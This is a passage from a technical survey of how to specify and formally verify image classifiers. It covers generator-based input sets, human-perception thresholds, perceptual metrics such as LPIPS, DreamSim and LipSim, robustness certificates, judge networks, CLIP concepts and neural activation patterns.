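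A counterexample may therefore result from an error in the generator. Serrano and colleagues consider it an advantage that their counterexamples are physical states, which a program can use without anyone looking at the pictures. This helps with collecting more data, but someone still has to look at the picture to find out whether the generator or the network being verified made the error. That takes little effort, since each counterexample has one picture. A successful proof doesn't single out any picture to inspect, so wrong images are more likely to go unnoticed when the network passes.

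If $Z$ is a small box around the most typical codes, the generator produces mostly good images but leaves out unusual ones. Enlarging the box usually covers more variety, but it also includes codes that were rare in training, for which the generator's output is less reliable. Choosing the box is much like choosing epsilon for a norm ball, in that someone has to check the result against human judgement.

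### Estimating how much a generator misses

Katz and colleagues propose a way to measure how well a generator covers the data. For each training image, they use a verifier to find the closest image that the generator can produce. The distances between these pairs of images can also be used to compare generators. However, a generator may reproduce its training images better than new ones, so images kept out of training give a fairer test.

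Suppose we choose a tolerance in advance and test 3,000 such images, drawn independently from the conditions in which the system will operate. For each one we look for a close match among the generator's images, using only codes in $Z$ and the state recorded for that image. (If we allowed any state, a view from 2 metres might match a generated view from 3 metres, for which the specification requires the wrong answer.) If the generator misses a share $q$ of all images, the chance that it matches all 3,000 is

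$$(1-q)^{3000}$$

For $q = 0.1\%$ this is just under 5%, so if all 3,000 images have a match, we can be 95% confident that the missed share is below about 0.1%. With $n$ images the limit is roughly $3/n$, which would be about 1% for 300 images.

The images must be independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 3,000 in 100 seconds, but they all show nearly the same scene and provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent images. A missed share of 0.1% can also matter in use, because at 30 images a second the proof doesn't cover 108 images an hour.

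The proof applies to the generated image, which matches the real one only to within the tolerance. We can extend it to the real image using the network's Lipschitz constant. If the constant is 0.2 metres per unit of L2 distance and the tolerance is 0.5, an error limit of 0.25 metres for generated images becomes 0.35 metres for real ones. We can also put a small norm ball around every generated image and prove the property for all the images in these balls together. This is harder, because each pixel becomes an unknown again.

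The estimate doesn't hold for images chosen by an attacker. It bounds how often an uncovered image comes up in ordinary use, but an attacker can look for one deliberately. If a strip of tape on the runway produces a view that the generator can't match, the attacker can put tape there every day.

We can estimate the share of wrong images in the same way, by asking people to label a random sample of 3,000 generated images. If they accept all of them, fewer than about 0.1% of the generator's images are wrong, with the same confidence. But a verifier checks every code, so one wrong image makes even a perfect network fail verification.

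### Requirements on the whole system

In many applications, the network can be wrong about some images as long as the whole system behaves well. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) argue in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* that research on adversarial examples should start from the specification of the whole system. In a self-driving car, for example, not every perception error leads to harm, and they would give priority to finding the errors that do.

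They suggest writing such specifications in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how something changes over time. If $p(t)$ is an aircraft's distance from the centreline after $t$ seconds, the requirement to stay within 10 metres of it for a minute is

$$\Box_{[0,60]}\; \big(|p(t)| < 10\big)$$

The square means "at every moment in this period". A diamond would mean "at some moment", which suits a requirement to reach the centre. Some of these logics also measure how strongly a system meets a requirement. If the aircraft is never more than 4 metres from the centreline during that minute, it meets the requirement here with 6 metres to spare.

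Suppose the taxiing controller's network always overestimates $p$ by 1 metre and is otherwise perfect. The steering rule stops turning the aircraft when the estimated distance and the heading error are both zero, so the aircraft ends up taxiing parallel to the centreline, 1 metre to one side. The network exceeds an error limit of 0.25 metres on every image, but the aircraft still meets the requirement to stay within 10 metres of the centreline. The two properties that Katz and colleagues proved are requirements of this second kind.

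A system requirement also doesn't depend on human judgement about what each picture shows, because anyone can measure whether an aircraft is on the runway. But a proof still needs to account for the images the camera could take from each position, and Katz and colleagues rely on their generator for these. If the generator can't produce a certain view, the proof doesn't cover what the aircraft would do when its camera captured that view. The proof also depends on their equations of motion, which assume no wind and a constant speed of 5 metres per second.

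For the same reason, the proof doesn't cover an attacker who alters the runway's markings, unless the generator was trained on images of altered markings. For some systems, the outcome to verify is the label itself. A filter that blocks violent pictures, for example, works correctly only if it blocks the ones people would call violent, so its specification has to include their judgement.

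## Specifications measured from human perception

Researchers have mostly chosen epsilon, the range of haze densities, and the box of latent codes by eye. They can instead measure how much of a named change, such as frost, people tolerate, or replace pixel distance with a distance fitted to people's judgements of similarity.

### How much change people tolerate

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) started from the principle that a change which doesn't affect people's answers shouldn't affect a network's either. They used a checklist of computer vision hazards to pick eight changes: brightness, contrast, frost, defocus blur, noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change.

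About 2,000 people recruited online saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and answered "car" or "not car". For each change, the researchers altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Five people judged each picture, whether original or altered, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers then ran a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 with four of the changes.

The same setting can affect two photographs very differently. For example, extra brightness helps in a dark picture and hides things in a bright one. Hu, Salay and colleagues therefore measure the result of the change, not the setting. They use VIF (visual information fidelity), an existing formula that compares an altered picture with its original and gives 1 for perfect quality. Their measure of visual change is

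$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$$

or 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. VIF suits changes that weaken or blur the image or add noise, so the method doesn't extend to rotations and shifts.

The threshold $t_c$ for each change is the point where people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals. To find it, the pictures are sorted by $\Delta_v$ and divided into intervals. A second threshold, $t_p$, marks the point where people's answers stop matching the answers to the originals. The baseline for $t_p$ is the agreement on the 5% of pictures that changed least, because people don't agree perfectly even on those.

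| Change | $t_c$, ImageNet | $t_p$, ImageNet | $t_c$, CIFAR-10 | $t_p$, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| RGB shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |

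For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead. The two thresholds can differ a lot, as they do for contrast. If people get 90 of 100 pictures right before and after a change but make their ten mistakes on different pictures each time, their accuracy stays the same even though 20 answers have changed.

Each threshold yields a requirement for the network. Correctness-preservation requires the network to be at least as accurate on altered pictures with $\Delta_v \le t_c$ as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires its answers on altered pictures with $\Delta_v \le t_p$ to match its answers on the originals at least as often as they do for the smallest changes. An engineer can check this second requirement on unlabelled pictures.

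### Thirteen networks under test

Hu, Salay and colleagues call these requirements "machine-verifiable", but they check them by testing rather than by proof. They alter randomly chosen pictures by random amounts within the threshold, run the network on them and estimate the averages. None of the 13 networks they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence.

The ImageNet networks' failures are weak evidence of a fault. ResNet50, for example, lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under noise, with a standard error of 0.61 points. To pass with that error, it would have had to do about one point better on noisy pictures than on the originals, which was impossible because it already got 99.5% of the originals right. The CIFAR-10 networks failed more clearly, losing between 0.8 and 8 points of accuracy depending on the network and how the pictures were changed.

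Both requirements also concern averages, so a network can meet them and still fail on particular pictures, which an attacker would look for. To get a proof for a single photograph, we could work out which brightness settings keep $\Delta_v$ below 0.87 and verify the network over that range, with the brightness formula added as extra layers. But the threshold is an average too, so some cars may have become invisible well before $\Delta_v$ reaches 0.87. For those, the proof would require the network to give an answer that people wouldn't give.

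The thresholds also depend on the number of participants. With fewer people, a drop in accuracy has to be larger before it counts as significant, so a smaller study would tend to produce more generous thresholds. The figures apply only to recognising cars at a glance in pictures like these. Hu, Salay and colleagues expect engineers to collect new data for each task and kind of image, and the gap between the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 columns supports this. Within ImageNet, the accuracy curves hardly changed when they used random subsets of 60% of the pictures.

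### Distances fitted to similarity judgements

A perceptual metric is a formula or network that takes two pictures and returns one number for how different they look. The best-known learned metric is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). Zhang, Isola and colleagues built it using 484,000 human judgements in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). For each judgement, a person saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, then chose the version closer to the original, typically in about three seconds.

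To compute LPIPS, we run both pictures through a network trained for some other task, such as classification. We collect the numbers it computes at several layers and rescale them into one long vector $\phi(x)$, called an embedding. The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two embeddings:

$$d(x,y) = \|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\|_2$$

The original version also learns weights for the layers from the human judgements. Zhang and colleagues found that the distance predicts people's choices much better than SSIM does, even without these weights. *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks* (2023) describes the result as close to human performance on their data.

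On other data the advantage can be small. *JLD* (2026) compares metrics with human ratings of distorted images. Over four datasets, one version of LPIPS has an average rank correlation of 0.80 with the human ratings, while PSNR, which ranks images by their L2 distance, has 0.76. On a fifth dataset the gap is much larger, 0.61 against 0.26. The paper's new metric uses no human labels, but on average it agrees with people better than every other metric compared, including those trained on human judgements.

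*DreamSim* (2023) covers larger differences between images, such as in pose, perspective, colour and the number of objects. Fu, Tamir and colleagues generated sets of three images that differ in these ways and asked people which of two was more like the third. They then tuned a combination of three large vision networks to predict the answers. On this dataset, DreamSim makes the same choice as people 96% of the time. The researchers aimed for comparisons that people make almost automatically and agree on, so the figure doesn't apply to harder cases.

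A specification needs a distance limit, but asking people which of two pictures is closer to an original doesn't directly establish how large the distances are. *UniSlider* (2026) asked people which of two edits changed an image more, in 15 scenes, and found that DreamSim's distances rose almost in proportion to perceived change. But it fitted a separate scale of perceived change for each scene, so the result doesn't show that a distance of 0.3 looks equally large in all of them. People may also disagree about which changes matter. *CLPIPS* (2026) points out that LPIPS has a single scale for everyone, although one person may care mainly about colour and another about content.

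### Training against perceptual attacks

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the norm ball with the set of pictures within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. Attacking inside this set is harder than in a norm ball because a neural network defines its boundary. Their strongest attack changes the picture to increase the classifier's error, with a penalty for leaving the set. They trained classifiers against a faster version of this attack and called the method perceptual adversarial training.

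A human study also tested whether LPIPS matches what people notice. Participants saw an ImageNet photograph and an attacked version of it for a second each, with a short gap between them, and answered "same" or "different". The study covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths and collected about 14,000 answers. The average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated strongly (0.94) with how often people noticed it. The correlation is between averages, so individual pictures may fit it much less well.

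The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. Spatial attacks bend the picture slightly, and "all four" is the percentage of pictures classified correctly under every attack in the preceding four columns.

| Trained against | Unaltered | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 1.0 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | LPIPS 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
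| L-infinity attacks | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 attacks | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| LPIPS attacks | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

The classifier in the last row withstood all four attacks on 27.8% of images without training on any of them, compared with 21.4% for the best classifier that trained on all four. This suggests that a perceptual distance addresses the main weakness of formulas for named changes by covering kinds of change that nobody listed. However, the classifier loses a good deal of accuracy on unaltered images, and its robustness inside the LPIPS set is still only 9.8%. All of these figures come from running attacks rather than from proofs of robustness.

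### A certificate in perceptual distance

A proof in perceptual distance can use the same argument as a Lipschitz certificate in pixel distance. Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" is 0.6 above its score for any other label, and this margin changes by at most 2 for each unit of perceptual distance. Then the margin can't reach zero within

$$r = \frac{0.6}{2} = 0.3$$

so every picture at a perceptual distance below 0.3 gets the label "cat".

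Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, built a classifier for which the factor of 2 is easy to prove. It stores a set of learned prototypes for each class and gives a picture the label of the nearest one. Suppose a picture is at distance 0.5 from the nearest "cat" prototype and 1.1 from the nearest prototype of any other class. If an attacker moves it by $r$, the first distance rises to at most $0.5 + r$ and the second falls to at least $1.1 - r$. The label stays "cat" as long as

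$$0.5 + r < 1.1 - r$$

which again gives $r < 0.3$. In general, the safe radius is half the gap between the two distances.

They use LPIPS as the distance and place the prototypes in the embedding space. The proof therefore only has to consider how far the embedding may move. It doesn't have to bound what happens inside the network that computes LPIPS, which is usually the hard part of verification. They also enlarge the certified radius by using properties of these embeddings, such as having no negative entries.

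The argument relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. LPIPS satisfies it because it is a straight-line distance between embeddings. DreamSim uses one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which can violate it. For embeddings at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the two short steps measure 0.5 each, but the direct distance is 1.5. Taking the square root of DreamSim's distance would fix this, because the square root is proportional to the straight-line distance between the embeddings when they are scaled to length 1.

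On CIFAR-10, the classifier gets 80.3% of unaltered images right. Its certified accuracy is 40.5%, apparently at an LPIPS distance of 0.5, the limit Laidlaw and colleagues used. That is more than four times the 9.8% accuracy of Laidlaw and colleagues' classifier, which was only tested against attacks. Voráček and Hein call this the first certificate in LPIPS distance, and later ones, if any exist, are hard to find.

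The same classifier is very fragile when distance is measured in pixels. Attacks within an L-infinity distance of 1/255 reduce its accuracy to 49%, and attacks within 8/255 reduce it to 0%. This is compatible with the certificate, which covers only pictures within a certain LPIPS distance of the original. For every certified image, an attack found a picture within 8/255 that the classifier labels differently, so that picture must lie outside the certified LPIPS distance. Yet the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that people would still give most pictures within 8/255 their original label.

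The certificate holds for LPIPS. It holds for human perception only as far as LPIPS matches people's judgements, including on pictures that an attacker has chosen to exploit differences between the two. Human judgements have little influence on the metric here, because Voráček and Hein, like Laidlaw and colleagues, use the version of LPIPS without the weights learned from them.

### Attacks on the metric

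Perceptual metrics are neural networks, so they have adversarial examples too. *R-LPIPS* (2023) shows that small pixel changes can make LPIPS return large distances between pictures with the same content, and presents a version trained to resist such changes.

In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) did the same to DreamSim. They changed each of 500 ImageNet pictures by an L2 norm of 1, which is too small to see in a photograph of ordinary size. The average DreamSim distance between a picture and its altered copy rose to about 0.6, which DreamSim normally gives to pictures of different things.

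Their remedy is a metric with a certificate. LipSim is a network with Lipschitz constant 1 that learns to imitate DreamSim's embeddings and then trains on the human comparisons. Its embeddings $f(x)$ have length 1, and its distance is one minus the product $f(x)\cdot f(y)$. To decide whether $x$ is closer to $x_1$ than to $x_0$, it computes

$$d(x,x_0) - d(x,x_1) = f(x)\cdot\big(f(x_1) - f(x_0)\big)$$

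and picks $x_1$ if the result is positive. Changing $x$ by an L2 length of $r$ moves $f(x)$ by at most $r$, so the result changes by at most $r\,\|f(x_1)-f(x_0)\|_2$. If the result is 0.1 and the embeddings of $x_0$ and $x_1$ are 0.5 apart, the choice is safe for any change up to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons on which each metric matches people's judgments when an attacker may change $x$. LipSim is trained with a target minimum margin, which is larger in the last row.

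| Metric | Unaltered | Attack, L2 0.5 | Attack, L2 2.0 | Certified, L2 36/255 | Certified, L2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 46.3 | 0.9 | – | – |
| LipSim, margin 0.2 | 85.6 | 82.9 | 72.2 | 62.9 | 11.2 |
| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 82.9 | – | – | 66.4 | 23.5 |

Random choices would agree with people half the time, so agreement of 0.9% means the attacker controls nearly every answer DreamSim gives. LipSim holds up far better under attack but agrees with people less often on unaltered pictures. Attacks with a change of 0.5 left 82.9% of LipSim's comparisons correct, but its certificate covers only 11.2%, even at the smaller size of 108/255, or about 0.42.

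These certificates apply to the metric's choice between two pictures, not to a classifier's output, and they still cover only changes within an L2 ball. However, a classifier built on LipSim's embeddings could avoid the fragility that Voráček and Hein found. Because the embedding has a Lipschitz constant of 1, two pictures at an L2 distance of 0.3 have embeddings at most 0.3 apart. A certificate of radius 0.3 in embedding distance therefore also covers the whole L2 ball of radius 0.3.

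A metric can also make the opposite error and assign a small distance to pictures that look different. The certified set can then include pictures that people would label differently, as it can with a norm ball that is too large. A Lipschitz bound on the metric does not prevent this, because even a useless metric that returned zero for every pair of pictures would satisfy it. Only comparison with human judgements can reveal such errors, and only for the pictures people have judged.

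*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) derives perceptual metrics from adversarially trained versions of CLIP, one of the three networks inside DreamSim. These metrics resist attacks better than earlier ones, but their robustness has been shown only by testing, without a certificate.

### Looking similar and having the same label

Even a metric that perfectly predicted how similar people find two pictures would not measure whether people give them the same label, which is what the full property depends on. A short stroke turns a 1 into a 7, and a speed-limit sign for 30 looks much like one for 80, so pictures that look alike can have different labels. A car on a clear day and the same car behind thick frost have the same label but can look very different. A radius small enough to separate the two speed limits will probably be too small to include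 both pictures of the car.

Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish the changes people can't notice, which are their target, from the larger set of changes that leave the true class alone. A sticker on a sign, for example, may be obvious without altering the sign's meaning. A set containing only unnoticeable changes is safe, but it is much smaller than the set of legal inputs.

Data for perceptual metrics can widen the gap between how similar two pictures look and whether people would give them the same label. Zhang and colleagues used small patches partly to reduce the influence of meaning on people's answers. DreamSim's data includes differences in pose and number, but people would label a picture of two dogs and a picture of three dogs "dog". *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites a finding that more accurate classifiers can produce worse perceptual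 metrics, possibly because a good classifier learns to ignore differences that don't affect the label, while people comparing two pictures still notice them.

A metric that matched labels exactly would be aligned in the sense of Lemma 4, and a classifier that picked the nearest example under that metric would make no mistakes on legal inputs. Voráček and Hein's classifier works this way, with LPIPS as the metric and learned prototypes as the examples. It is 80.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, so LPIPS is well short of alignment on that dataset.

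A less ambitious aim is to find a perceptual radius within which people still give a picture the same label. Hu, Salay and colleagues come closest in method, because they asked people what a picture showed. Laidlaw and colleagues asked only whether two pictures were the same, and they used ImageNet photographs, so their study doesn't establish what people would call a CIFAR-10 picture at an LPIPS distance of 0.5. To find out, researchers would have to search within that distance for pictures likely to change the human label, as Tramèr and colleagues did within norm balls, and ask people to label them.

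## A trained network as the judge in the specification

A perceptual metric predicts how similar two pictures look to people. We could instead train a network to predict what people would say a single picture shows, and use it in the specification in place of the labelling oracle. Call it the judge network $J$, and let $J_y(x)$ be its score for the claim that $x$ clearly shows class $y$. With a threshold $t$, the property to prove is

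$$\text{for every } x \text{ and } y: \quad \text{if } J_y(x) \ge t, \text{ then } f(x) = y$$

This specification has no starting image and no epsilon, like the full property. A verifier can compute with $J$ because it is a known function, unlike the oracle.

### Joining the judge to the classifier

Both networks have to receive the same picture, so we stack them side by side. Each layer of the combined network contains a layer of $f$ and a layer of $J$, with no connections between the two. If one network has fewer layers, it can pass its scores on unchanged, because $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z) = z$. The combined network takes $x$ once and returns both sets of scores. Writing $F_k$ for the classifier's score for label $k$, a counterexample is any picture with

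$$J_y(x) \ge t \quad \text{and} \quad F_k(x) \ge F_y(x) \ \text{ for some } k \neq y$$

The threshold can apply to the judge's raw scores, so the verifier doesn't have to handle the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities. For a judge whose only outputs are "yes" and "no", a probability of at least 95% for "yes" means that the "yes" score is at least $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ above the "no" score.

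In the new query format from Roy and colleagues, a single query can refer to both networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that most verifiers' own query languages don't allow this.

The earlier two-number example shows what a judge adds. Both numbers run from 0 to 1, and people ignore $u$ and answer A if $v$ is at most 0.3. Suppose the classifier answers A when $0.3 - v - 0.05u$ is positive, so the lighting $u$ affects it slightly. The judge's score for A is $0.3 - v$. At $t = 0.1$, the judge accepts every point in the strip where $v$ is at most 0.2. The classifier's margin there is at least $0.3 - 0.2 - 0.05 = 0.05$, so the proof succeeds for the whole strip, including $(1, 0)$, which no correct norm ball around $(0, 0)$ could contain. At $t = 0$, the judge accepts points up to $v = 0.3$, and the verifier finds a counterexample at $(1, 0.3)$,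 where the margin is −0.05.

Bounding the two networks separately wouldn't give this proof, because over the full range of inputs the classifier's margin lies between −0.75 and 0.3, which includes both positive and negative values. The verifier first has to use the judge's score to exclude points with $v$ above 0.2. A norm ball or a box of latent codes directly defines which inputs to cover, but here the verifier starts with all possible pictures and has to work out which ones the judge accepts, which is much harder for large networks.

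### What the judge's errors do to a proof

If the judge always agreed with people, this property would be the same as the full property. A real judge makes errors, and their effect on the proof depends on the kind of error.

The judge may reject a picture it should accept. For example, it might score a stop sign half covered in snow 0.4, below the threshold of 0.9, even though everyone would still recognise the sign. The classifier could then label the sign a speed limit and still satisfy the property. The proof remains valid but covers fewer pictures than it appears to. If the judge rejected every picture, every classifier would satisfy the property. We can estimate how much the proof misses by running the judge on pictures that people have labelled and counting the clear ones it rejects.

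The judge may also accept a picture that means nothing to people. If it gives a square of coloured static a score of 0.97 for "stop sign", the property requires the classifier to answer "stop sign" too. A classifier that gives any other answer fails the check, even if it classifies every real sign correctly. Because the verifier has to consider every possible picture, one such picture can block the proof.

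The judge's most harmful error is accepting the wrong label. Suppose an attacker adds faint noise to a clear picture of a 30 km/h sign, and the judge scores the noisy picture 0.95 for "80". The property then requires the classifier to output "80", so a classifier proved to satisfy it is guaranteed to misread the sign. Any classifier that passes verification must repeat every such error, so an ordinary network with many adversarial examples would make a poor judge.

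With a higher threshold, the judge accepts fewer meaningless and mislabelled pictures, but also fewer legal ones. The worst errors remain, because an attacker can look for pictures on which the judge is wrong and confident. A judge with a small Lipschitz constant would limit how much faint noise can change the score. If the score changes by at most 1 per unit of L2 distance, noise of length 0.42 can raise the score for "80" to 0.9 only if the clean picture already scored at least 0.48 for "80". This helps if the judge gives clean pictures low scores for wrong labels.

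As with a generator, a person can look at a counterexample to see which network made the mistake. But if both networks make the same mistake, there is no counterexample. This is likely when they have learned from the same data, for example if all the stop signs in it were clean and in daylight.

### Experiments with small judges

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) introduced this kind of specification. Its main example is a network that steers a car. A separate network detects stop signs, and the property requires the steering network to slow the car whenever the detector's output is "yes". The judge and the network under test can therefore perform different tasks.

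They recommend training the judge on different data from the network under test, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that researchers share judges publicly and that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could provide reference judges. A public body could then measure a judge's errors once for everyone, though any error the body missed would become a requirement for every product it tested.

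They extended the verifier Marabou to handle several networks and ran 2,200 checks on a laptop, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The checks used handwritten digits and ten kinds of German traffic sign, and covered three properties:

| Property | Pictures | Input numbers | Hidden neurons, tested network | Hidden neurons, second network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the judge detects a class, the classifier must name it | digits | 784 | 30 | 30 | refuted, apart from one timeout |
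| The same | signs | 256 | 36 | 15 | proved every time |
| On ordinary pictures, the classifier must be confident | digits | 196 | 10 | 10 | refuted |
| The same | signs | 256 | 10 | 10 | refuted |
| Two networks must give nearly the same scores | digits | 784 | 60 | 60 | refuted |
| The same | signs | 256 | 105 | 105 | refuted |

The first property, the judge property defined above, accounts for 50 checks on each set of pictures, so only 50 of the 2,200 checks ended in a proof. Xie and colleagues point out that they hadn't trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties. They showed, as they had intended, that existing verifiers can handle such specifications, but only for networks with at most about a hundred hidden neurons.

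The 50 proofs on traffic signs are surprising because they mean that the classifier agrees with the judge on every possible 16-by-16 picture the judge accepts, including any static. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains this. Alternatively, some judges may accept almost nothing, or a classifier may give the same answer almost everywhere. The evaluation doesn't report the accuracy of either network, so the proofs are hard to interpret. Running each judge on a few ordinary pictures of its sign would show whether it accepts them.

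The second property is meant to exclude meaningless pictures. It applies only to pictures that its second network, an autoencoder, reconstructs with a small error, because an autoencoder usually reconstructs pictures like those in its training data better than others. When Xie and colleagues removed this condition, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to a picture in the dataset. With the condition, the two counterexamples they show look more like digits. Two selected pictures are weak evidence, but they suggest that an autoencoder can exclude at least some of the noise.

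*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses a different model, a flow model, to decide which pictures are typical. This network can run in both directions, turning a latent code into a picture and the picture back into the same code. It also assigns each picture a probability density, which measures how typical the picture is of the training data. Users can limit verification to the most typical pictures, for example those that make up 95% of the model's probability. For a single latent number with the Laplace distribution they favour, a share $1 - e^{-r}$ of codes lies within $r$ of zero, so $r = 3$ covers 95%. With more numbers, the codes form an L1 ball, meaning that their absolute values add up to at most a fixed limit, and existing verifiers can handle this shape.

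Because every picture needs its own code, the code is as long as the picture, and the verifier has as many unknowns as it would for a norm ball. The flow model also doesn't supply labels. Abu Zaid and colleagues illustrate their method with a property that doesn't need them. It requires a classifier to be confident whenever it outputs "0" or "9", so a classifier that confidently labeled every 9 as a 0 could satisfy it. A legal picture can also be rare, so the snow-covered stop sign might fall outside the 95%.

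### Concepts as the judge

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use CLIP as the judge. CLIP learned from pictures with captions and gives both pictures and sentences an embedding in the same space. A picture of a truck should lie in nearly the same direction as the sentence "a photo of a metallic object". This makes it possible to write a specification in ordinary words, for example:

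$$\text{if } f(x) = \text{truck}, \text{ then wheels} > \text{ears}$$

The second part means the picture is closer in direction to sentences about wheels than to sentences about ears. This property checks whether the reason for the classifier's answer is sensible, not whether the answer is right. The language can also express conditions closer to a judge property, such as requiring the answer "truck" or "car" for anything metallic with wheels and no ears.

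Mangal and colleagues used a ResNet18 classifier trained to sort photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 96.73%, compared with 98.79% for CLIP on the same test. Running CLIP's image encoder inside the proof would have taken too much computation, so they divided the classifier into an encoder, which turns the picture into an embedding $w$ of 512 numbers, and a head, which computes the ten class scores from $w$. They then fitted a linear map, $z = Mw + d$, from the classifier's embeddings to CLIP's.

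With this translation, the condition "wheels > ears" becomes simple. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are CLIP's embeddings for wheels and ears, it requires

$$\frac{z \cdot q_1}{\|z\|\,\|q_1\|} > \frac{z \cdot q_2}{\|z\|\,\|q_2\|}$$

The length $\|z\|$ cancels from both sides, which leaves a linear condition on $w$. The head of ResNet18 is also linear, so each check takes only seconds.

The researchers derived 522 such comparisons from a dataset in which people had marked 18 attributes, and tried to prove only those that held on more than 95% of the training pictures. The first region of embeddings they tried to cover was the smallest box around the embeddings of all pictures that the classifier labels "truck". Using only correctly classified pictures made the violations smaller, and splitting the class into 11 boxes reduced them further. Two of the 11 boxes had no violations, but each contained only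 one embedding.

Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness. They found that violations often came from noise in the box, meaning embeddings unlike those of real pictures. They write that describing exactly which embeddings come from realistic pictures is an unsolved problem. They also say the proofs are sound only relative to how the judge represents the concepts. They tested this representation by checking how often the expected comparisons held on test pictures.

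Adversarial examples pose a further problem because this judge receives the picture only after the classifier's encoder has processed it. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier labels a picture of a plane "ship". CLIP correctly labels it "plane" from the pixels, but CLIP's labelling method also gives "ship" when it receives the classifier's translated embedding.

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) shows how common this is. Using the same kind of classifier and dataset, it traces about 90% of adversarial inputs to errors in the encoder. By the paper's definition, these are cases in which CLIP is right when it receives the pixels but gives a different answer when it receives the translated embedding instead. Most of the attacks therefore mislead both the classifier and the judge that makes the proof computationally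 feasible.

Their paper uses the concepts for debugging and for checks during operation, not for proofs. The check compares each new picture's pattern of concepts with the patterns from earlier correct and incorrect answers, and detects errors with about 80% accuracy. If that rate applies equally to right and wrong answers, and the classifier is wrong on 33 of 1,000 pictures, the check flags about 26 errors and 193 correct answers. Its warnings could prompt a second look, but most would be false.

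### Regions taken from the network under test

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), Geng, Le and colleagues build specifications from the classifier itself. A neuron in a ReLU network is active if its output is positive and inactive otherwise. For each digit, the researchers list the neurons that are active for at least 99% of its training images and those that are inactive for at least 99%. An image follows this list, called a neural activation pattern, if every listed neuron is in its listed state. The verifier Marabou then checks whether every possible input that follows the pattern is classified as that digit.

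For the digit 1, the proof succeeded for a network with four layers of 256 neurons. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, whereas small norm balls around the training images cover almost none. Geng and colleagues therefore suggest that the pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in this dataset. A looser pattern, which lists only neurons that behave the same way for every training image of a 1, covers 99% of the test images, but it also includes inputs that the network labels as other digits.

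However, the proof shows only that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern as a "1". For any particular photograph, we could find that out by running the network. If someone had swapped the labels of all the 1s and 7s before training, the same method could find and prove a pattern for "7" that covers most images of a 1.

A pattern can still be useful evidence that an answer is right. Across all ten digits, the patterns at the 99% setting cover 7,815 test images with the intended label and only 24 with another. But these are ordinary test images, so the counts don't measure how often an attacker could make a 7 follow the pattern for 1. Geng and colleagues show one image that follows the pattern for 1 although the dataset labels it a 7. They regard such images as mislabelled because the images also look alike to people, which can't be determined from the pattern alone.

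They also combined patterns with norm balls, requiring an image to lie in the ball and follow the pattern. On CIFAR-10 this gave proofs for three of seven images at an L-infinity radius of 0.12, ten times the radius at which attacks had succeeded without the pattern. Each proof rules out only one wrong label. More importantly, the pattern can exclude the images an attacker would use, so a proof at the larger radius doesn't mean the whole ball is safe. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns with as few neurons as possible, which cover larger regions of inputs.

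*Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen) presents MaRVeL, a system that instead looks for the largest box around an image in which the classifier's label stays constant. Each input number has its own limits, so the box can extend far in directions that don't affect the label. An optimiser proposes a box, and a verifier (the "oracle" in the title) finds the points in it where the classifier comes closest to changing its label. The optimiser uses these points to determine where to expand or shrink the box. The boxes are on average 5.1 times as wide as those of earlier methods, but finding them takes about 20 times as long.

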